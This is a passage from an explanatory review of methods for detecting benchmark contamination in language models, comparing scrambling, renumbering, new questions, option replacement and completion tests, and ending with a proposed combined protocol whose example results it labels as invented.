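This supports the idea behind the argument from a falling score, since it shows that recall can depend entirely on familiar wording. It also shows that a heavily contaminated model can fail on altered questions, so failing them does not prove that the training set was clean.

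However, these models, which had between 34 million and 344 million parameters, could succeed only by recall. Without contamination, they scored close to zero on the original questions too. A larger model that can both recall and reason would probably lose only part of its score, and trouble reading a scrambled question could lower the score by the same amount. Rewording also differs from scrambling because the model can't reverse it to recover the memorized text.

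Schaeffer and colleagues found that recall in these models also suffered when they raised the temperature from 0 to 1, which makes the output more random. The change cut the scores of highly contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, with the largest losses on long solutions. For the largest model, trained with 316 copies of the test, accuracy fell by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on those of 400 tokens. A model reciting a long solution can go wrong at any token and may be unable to recover. Recall of a short answer, such as a number or a multiple-choice option, may survive disturbances that would ruin a recited solution.

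### Spelling errors and known contamination

Larger models gave a very different result when the change was only a few misspellings. For *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025), Sun, Wang and colleagues chose ten open models with 3 to 34 billion parameters that had passed three checks for contamination. They trained the models on the test questions and answers of five benchmarks, including GSM8K. In the mild version, they mixed the test data with 20,000 other examples. In the intensive version, they trained the models on the test data alone, in three passes.

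Mild contamination raised GSM8K scores by 1 to 37 points, and intensive contamination raised them by 3 to 55. The researchers also gave the models altered questions, including some with typing errors such as "Which statemnt best descibes the efect of the Sun on the oceans?" They measured resistance, their term for the share of questions whose result, right or wrong, stayed the same after contamination. If misspelling a question stops a model from recalling its answer, resistance should be higher with typing errors than without them.

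| GSM8K questions | Resistance, mild contamination | Resistance, intensive contamination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original spelling | 0.748 | 0.737 |
| Typing errors | 0.743 | 0.729 |

Adding typing errors did not reduce the effect of contamination. Mild contamination changed the result on about 25% of questions with the original spelling and about 26% of those with errors. Even before any contamination, when recall played no part, typing errors changed whether the models were right on about 13% of GSM8K questions.

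Resistance is an imperfect measure of recall, because it also counts questions that a model got right before the extra training and wrong afterwards. After mild contamination, one model got 22% of the GSM8K questions it had previously answered correctly wrong. The models may also have learned something general about solving or formatting such problems from the extra training.

RepliQA, a benchmark about fictional people and places, gives clearer evidence because general skills help less with invented facts. After mild contamination, resistance was 0.709 with the original wording, 0.757 with typing errors and 0.966 with the questions in Chinese. The models could apparently still use most of what they had memorized when questions contained typing errors, but very little when the questions were in Chinese.

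Sun and colleagues used errors much lighter than a full scramble, and a model with billions of parameters can easily read "statemnt". Their results therefore can't show what would happen if every word were scrambled. A search found no experiment that applied a full letter scramble or word shuffle to models with known contamination, so the central assumption behind using scrambled benchmarks to detect recall seems largely untested.

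### The best case for scrambling

Defenders of the test could reply that unscrambling is a kind of reasoning. A patient person can restore "kebar" by trying different letter orders and checking which word fits the sentence. If the prompt states a rule, such as reversing each word, the person only has to apply it. On this view, a model that can solve the baker problem but can't undo a simple scramble lacks a general ability to work things out, and the reason for its failure hardly matters.

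This is a fair point about models that write out their steps, particularly when a fixed rule can restore the text exactly. It is weaker for models that must answer immediately, because they receive tokens rather than letters. It also doesn't fit well with Llama-2-13b's scores, which improved after practice on scrambled articles alone. And even if failing to unscramble text is a failure of reasoning, the model may still have reasoned its way to its answers on the original questions rather than recalled them.

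Scrambling also has practical advantages over writing new questions. A recoverable scramble leaves the problem and its answer unchanged, so any difference in score must come from the form of the text or from chance. New questions may be easier or harder than the old ones, and someone has to write and check them.

Researchers could use this advantage much better by scrambling both questions that a model has seen and similar ones that it hasn't. Using the approach of Sun and colleagues, they could split a benchmark in half at random, train a model on one half and scramble both. Random assignment would make the two halves about equally hard to read and solve, so if scrambling lowered the model's accuracy clearly more on one half than on the other, the difference would have to come from the training.

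If recall depends on exact wording, scrambling should lower accuracy more on questions the model has seen than on those it hasn't. If the model can recognise a question from a few words, or uses its memory to unscramble the text, scrambling should lower accuracy less on the seen questions. These effects could cancel out, so equal losses wouldn't prove that recall played no part. Adding a version of the same questions whose original text can't be recovered would help detect recall, because a model that recalls answers from a few remaining words should beat the guessing rate only on the half it has seen.

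## Other tests that separate recall from reasoning

Researchers can run other tests of recall on almost any model, though few can train a model on half a benchmark. These tests change things that scrambling does not, such as the numbers in a problem or the options in a quiz, and they fail in different ways. Running one or two of them on the scrambled items can answer questions that the scrambled scores leave open.

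### Replacing letters consistently

Unlike a random scramble, a consistent replacement keeps a word's letters in order and replaces each letter with the same substitute every time. If every letter becomes the next one in the alphabet, "rolls" turns into "spmmt" all three times it appears in the baker problem.

This makes the text easier to decode but doesn't help much in detecting recall, because a model that decodes the text has recovered the wording it may have memorized.

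In *LingOly-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2025) took 82 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, the contest that Majmudar and Filatova also used, and respelled the unfamiliar language while leaving the English intact. Solvers don't need to recover the original spelling, because they can work out the grammar from the examples by following the same steps in the new spelling. A model that already knows the language, or remembers the published answers, loses most of that advantage.

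A random scramble would ruin these puzzles by mixing each word's ending into its stem. Even replacing letters consistently can ruin them. In Turkish, the suffix meaning "without" is *-siz* after e or i and *-suz* after o or u, so "without a home" is *evsiz* and "without salt" is *tuzsuz*. If e and i trade places with o and u, these become *ovsuz* and *tizsiz*, and the suffix still matches the vowel before it. A careless replacement might give *ovsaz*, which hides the pattern. Khouja and colleagues therefore wrote separate rules for each puzzle. They also left unchanged people's names and any borrowed words that a solver might need as clues.

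The best models scored about 59% on the original puzzles and at most 48% on the respelled ones. Part of the difference comes from recalling facts about the language. Without the information needed to solve the puzzles, GPT-4o still got 8% right in the original spelling, compared with 2% in the new one. For example, it correctly translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh.

Recall of specific puzzles can't fully explain the drop, because scores also fell on five puzzles from 2025 that the organisers had not yet published online. On these, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 25% to 15%, and GPT-4o from 16% to 9%.

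The new spelling may also make the puzzles harder to solve by reasoning. To measure this, Khouja and colleagues gave each of 172 people who spoke only English one of six easy puzzles. Those with the original spelling averaged 21.7%, and those with a new spelling averaged 16.0%. These people didn't know the languages, so the models' scores would probably have fallen somewhat even if the models had recalled nothing.

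It is unclear whether the models' scores fell more than people's did. The paper's main text reports that the models lost 8.6 points on the same six puzzles, from a starting score of 45%, while an appendix reports a loss of 12.8 points from 27.8%. As a share of the starting score, people lost 26% and the models lost either 19% or 46%. The human figure is rough because about half the participants did no better than guessing.

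Unfamiliar tokens are another possible cause. Khouja and colleagues tested this on Aya-23-35B, a multilingual model, by breaking up the words of the puzzle language in both spellings:

| How the model received the words | Original spelling | New spelling | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal tokens | 8.7% | 5.0% | 3.7 points |
| Dashes between letters | 5.1% | 4.5% | 0.6 points |
| One letter per token | 5.3% | 3.5% | 1.8 points |

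They conclude that tokens alone don't explain the lower scores, since neither change raised them. But breaking up both spellings cut the difference between their scores by at least half, so familiar tokens may have given the original spelling part of its advantage. The model got fewer than one answer in ten right, which is too few to tell whether they did.

### Writing new questions

A model can't have memorized a question written after its training ended. Zhang and colleagues relied on this in 2024 when they wrote GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems designed to match GSM8K in style and difficulty.

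The hard part is making the new problems as difficult as the old GSM8K ones, so the researchers tested this. People asked to pick out the one new problem in a group of five were right 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. Another group solved an average of 4.07 old problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.36 new ones in the same amount of time. Two models trained on text from before GSM8K existed also scored about the same on both sets.

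The largest fall in accuracy was 13% in an early version of the paper and 8% in the final version. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to lose more accuracy (a squared rank correlation of 0.36), which suggests that they had memorized some of it. Zhang and colleagues don't think memorization explains the whole fall. Developers may have trained their models on similar problems, or released whichever version scored best on GSM8K, and either would raise the GSM8K score even if the model recalled none of the problems.

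The results also show that a contaminated model can still reason. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, scored 6% lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them.

Testing models on newly written problems is probably the cleanest way to detect item recall, but it is expensive and reliable only until models train on those problems. Zhang and colleagues' annotators drafted 2,108 problems to get 1,205 usable ones. The team promised to publish the set by June 2025, so models trained since then may have seen it.

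### Changing the numbers

It is cheaper to put new numbers into an old problem. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names, new numbers or both. The solution steps stayed the same. They tested models from 2024 and earlier, including these:

| Model | Original | New names | New numbers | Both |
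| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma2-9b | 87.0% | 88.6% | 83.1% | 79.1% |
| Mathstral-7b | 80.0% | 81.0% | 77.3% | 74.0% |
| Llama3-8b | 74.0% | 75.6% | 75.5% | 74.6% |

Changing the names did not lower the scores of these three models, but changing the numbers lowered two of them. Across all the models, changing both lowered scores by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for GPT-4o to 9.2 points for an early Mistral model.

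Both item recall and harder arithmetic would produce this pattern. In the template that Mirzadeh and colleagues print, the original answer is 14 and the new answers range from 85 to almost 200. They report that models remain accurate at arithmetic in this range, but the larger numbers could still have a small effect.

Wrong answers can help distinguish the two explanations. Suppose the baker now fills 8 trays with 11 rolls each and sells 60, which leaves 28. A model that answers 27 has probably made a slip, while one that answers 22, the answer to the published problem, has probably recalled it. Researchers should therefore count how often a model gives the old answer to a renumbered question.

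*GSM-Symbolic* is better known for another test, which adds a detail that doesn't affect the answer. In a problem about counting kiwis, five of Sunday's kiwis are "a bit smaller than average". OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted them and got 185 instead of 190. Such details lowered accuracy by 17.5 to 65.7 points, which Mirzadeh and colleagues took as evidence of pattern matching rather than reasoning.

That conclusion hasn't held up well for newer models. Mirzadeh and colleagues did not release this part of their data, so a replication in March 2026 used new distracting details that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for 945 questions. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the questions. Across all 945, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. But many of the details, such as a second price for the same item, could reasonably have affected the answer. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the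 945 details to be irrelevant, and on those questions no model's accuracy fell by more than 2 points, which could be chance.

The models may therefore have been making a sensible guess about why the question mentioned the detail. But the filtering could exaggerate the recovery, because a language model may label as ambiguous the same details that confuse language models. A check by people would be more convincing. This test measures how models handle distractions, so a fall in accuracy on it is not a sign of item recall.

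### Changing the method

Changing the numbers in a problem leaves the solution method intact, so a model can still succeed by repeating steps it learned from similar problems. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) tests for this with two modified versions of 279 of the hardest problems in MATH. Both versions make similarly modest changes to the text, but only one requires a different solution method.

The baker problem can illustrate the second kind. If the baker sells "50% of the rolls" instead of "50 of the rolls", the text barely changes, but the last step is now to halve 72 rather than subtract 50 from it. The correct answer is 36, but a model that follows the familiar steps will still get 22.

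Accuracy on the changed-method problems fell by 16.49% for o1-mini and 12.9% for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The researchers found that models sometimes applied a learned method without checking whether it still fitted, and did so more often when the prompt included the original problem as a worked example. This behavior is closer to the "muscle memory" that Nwadike and colleagues describe than to item recall or full reasoning.

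A problem that needs a new method may also be harder. Researchers could rule this out by giving both versions to people, or to a model trained before the original problems were published, as Zhang and colleagues did for GSM1k.

### Taking away the right option

Most quiz questions have no numbers to change, so renumbering doesn't work for them. *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) instead replaces the correct option with "None of the other answers", which becomes the correct choice, and leaves the question and the wrong options unchanged. The test used 13,346 MMLU questions and 950 from private university entrance exams.

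Accuracy fell by an average of 57% on MMLU and 50% on the private exams. These are shares of the original score, not percentage points. The differences between models on the English MMLU questions were large:

| Model | Original options | Correct option replaced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 66% | 9% |

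Memory can still help a model when "None of the other answers" replaces the correct option. If a question asks for the capital of Australia and lists Sydney, Melbourne and Perth, a model that remembers "Canberra" can see that it is missing and choose "None of the other answers". Sánchez Salido and colleagues argue that a model can no longer succeed by memory alone, because nothing connects the new option to the question. But the extra step in this example is small, and the answer still depends on recall.

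The scores also reflect a bias against the new option. Six of the 16 models scored below 25%, the score expected from random guessing among four options. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models have learned from ordinary tests that "none of the others" is rarely correct. A useful control would replace a wrong answer with this option and record how often the model picks it.

They see the larger fall on the public questions as a further sign of contamination, which is suggestive, although the two tests also differ in their subjects. They also cite a larger fall in each test's original language, but their own averages contradict this. The fall on MMLU was 56.9% in the original English and 58.4% in the Spanish translation, and the fall on the private exams was 49.8% in the original Spanish and 50.2% in English.

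### Completing a truncated question

The tests so far measure recall indirectly, through accuracy. A completion test checks for memorized text directly, by giving a model the beginning of a question to see whether it can produce the rest. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems.

Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. In one example, a related Qwen model was given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", correctly filled in that the question was about 2²⁴ being a perfect nth power, and then solved it. Neither Qwen2.5-Math-7B nor Llama3.1-8B reproduced any of the endings for 100 problems from a benchmark released in 2025, after the Qwen model.

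Wu and colleagues also counted how often the models gave the right answer after seeing only the first 60% of a problem. Qwen did so for 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems and Llama for 2.4%. A right answer here resembles a right answer to an unrecoverable scramble, since the missing part usually contains information the answer depends on.

A completion test can also give false alarms, because some endings are easy to guess. The baker problem has 19 words. After the first 80%, only "How many rolls remain?" is left, and a model could guess that without having seen the problem. After the first 60%, the remainder begins with the number 50, which is much harder to guess.

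Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, measured this problem in seven open models. He counted an ending as reproduced if it overlapped closely with the original. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rate was 31.5% when at most eight words were missing and 5.5% when at least 25 were. To find out how many of these matches were false alarms, he ran the same test on 60 AIME problems from 2025 and 2026, which most of the models could not have seen:

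| Share of the problem shown | Close overlap | Exact match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 2.1% | 0% |
| 80% | 13.1% | 8.6% |

AIME problems often end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that remains after the first 80%. Wu and colleagues' figure of 54.6% is more reliable because they showed 60% of each problem and required an exact match.

Anand recommends showing the model no more than 60% of a problem, leaving at least 15 words for it to complete, and running the same test on new problems in the same style. He also suggests comparing models from different developers, since an ending that they can all supply may be predictable rather than memorized. However, this comparison could hide real recall of famous items. All nine models in *The Riddle Riddle* could complete the riddle about speaking without a mouth, surely because they had all seen it.

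A model that fails to complete a question may still be contaminated. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is a further-trained version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but it exactly reproduced the endings of only 2.6% of the MATH-500 problems. It might have lost the ability to recite the problems while keeping some of the benefit of having seen them.

### Linking recall to accuracy item by item

A model that can recite a question may still work out the answer. To find out whether recall affects the answers, researchers can measure recall and accuracy on the same items. *The Riddle Riddle* does this with 30 pairs of riddles, each with a well-known riddle and a version with the trick removed. One original is "Has keys but can't open locks. What am I?", and the answer is a piano. In the altered version, it has keys and can open locks, so a locksmith or a keychain is a correct answer.

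Models did much better on the originals, while 100 human participants did better on the altered riddles. The first column of figures shows how many of the original riddles a model could complete almost word for word after seeing the first 40% of each.

| Solver | Riddles completed | Correct on originals | Correct on altered riddles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
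| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| Average of nine models | – | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | – | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The researchers then compared recall and accuracy for each model and riddle. The better a model could complete a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. A one-standard-deviation increase in recall multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.43 on the originals and 0.76 on the altered riddles. If a model would otherwise have a 50% chance of answering correctly, that increase would raise its chance to about 59% on an original riddle and lower it to about 43% on an altered one.

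This is stronger evidence than the correlation between models' overall scores, because a model's general ability wouldn't explain why recall was associated with worse answers on the altered versions.

Recall doesn't always mislead a model. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed the same share of riddles, but Gemini usually noticed that the trick had been removed. All the models answered without extended reasoning, so they might do better if they could check their first idea.

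Some of the altered riddles are also strange questions. One asks how a cowboy could arrive on Sunday, stay one night and leave on Monday. Asking how something so ordinary is possible seems to hint at a trick, so it isn't entirely unreasonable for a model to look for one.

### Choosing a test to run beside a scramble

| Test | What changes | What stays the same | What it can reveal | Main source of error |
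| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consistent respelling | Spelling of an unfamiliar language | Grammar and solution steps | Knowledge of the language or the published answers | The new spelling may be harder to work with |
| New questions | Wording, numbers and answers | Style and intended difficulty | Item recall across a benchmark | The new set may be easier or harder |
| New numbers | Numbers and answers | Wording and solution steps | Item recall | The arithmetic may be harder |
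| New method | A detail that changes the solution | Most of the wording | Learned steps applied out of habit | The new problem may be harder |
| None of the others | The correct option | The question and the wrong options | Reliance on a familiar option | Models may avoid the new option |
| Completion | The end of the question is missing | The beginning | Memorized wording | Some endings are guessable, and some contaminated models can't recite |
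| Recall matched to altered items | A detail that changes the answer | Most of the wording | Whether recall affects the answers | The old answer may still be a reasonable reading |

For scrambled word problems, changing the numbers and running a completion test work well together, and both take little effort. The completion test identifies questions the model has probably memorized, and changing the numbers shows whether the model depends on that memory to answer them.

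### A combined protocol

Suppose a researcher has 200 published word problems, including the one about the kiwis.

1. **Test for completion.** Cut each problem just before a number, showing at most 60% and leaving at least 15 words. For the kiwi problem, the model sees "Oliver gathers 44 kiwis on Friday. Then he gathers" and has to continue with 58 and the other 22 words. Count an item as recited only if the ending matches exactly.
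2. **Change the numbers.** Choose new ones of about the same size and calculate the new answer. With 37 and 62 in place of 44 and 58, Oliver has 173 kiwis instead of 190.
3. **Scramble both versions.** Use the same letter scramble for each, so that only the numerals differ. The first sentence becomes "revlOi tgahesr 44 wkisi no dyaFri" in one and "revlOi tgahesr 37 wkisi no dyaFri" in the other.
4. **Ask for the answers.** Give the model all four versions in separate requests with the same instructions. For the renumbered versions, also record how often it gives the published answer.
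5. **Compare the recited items with the rest.** Run the control conditions for the scramble as well, to see how much of the text the model can read.

Here are some invented results for a model that recites 60 of the 200 problems:

| Version | 60 recited items | 140 other items | All 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 57 (95%) | 112 (80%) | 84.5% |
| New numbers | 42 (70%) | 109 (78%) | 75.5% |
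| Scrambled | 48 (80%) | 84 (60%) | 66.0% |
| Scrambled, new numbers | 33 (55%) | 81 (58%) | 57.0% |

Scrambling lowers the score on the original problems by 18.5 points, from 84.5% to 66.0%. It lowers the score by the same amount when the problems have new numbers and the published answers no longer apply. The drop therefore looks like difficulty reading the scrambled text. With only the original and scrambled scores, the researcher might attribute it to memorization.

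The evidence that the model relies on recall comes from changing the numbers in the problems. Its score fell by 25 points on the items it had recited and by only about 2 on the others. If 14 of its 18 wrong answers on the renumbered recited items matched the published answers, there would be little doubt that recall caused the drop.

The model can also recall answers when the questions are scrambled. On the recited items, it scores 80% on scrambled text with the published numbers and 55% with new numbers, the same 25-point difference as on clean text. It apparently reads enough of each scrambled question to recognise it, then recalls the answer.

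The researcher should also check whether the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. Suppose that after the numbers were changed, the model got 17 recited items wrong that it had previously got right, and 2 right that it had previously got wrong. Suppose the corresponding counts for the other items were 10 and 7. Accuracy would then have fallen by 23 percentage points more on the recited items than on the others, with a 95% interval of about 9 to 37.

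If the new numbers had also lowered accuracy on the other 140 items, the model might have memorized some of those problems without being able to recite them, or the new arithmetic might be harder. To find out which, the researcher could write 50 new problems in the same style and then change their numbers in the same way. The model can't have memorized either version, so any consistent drop in accuracy from the first version to the second would have to come from the arithmetic.
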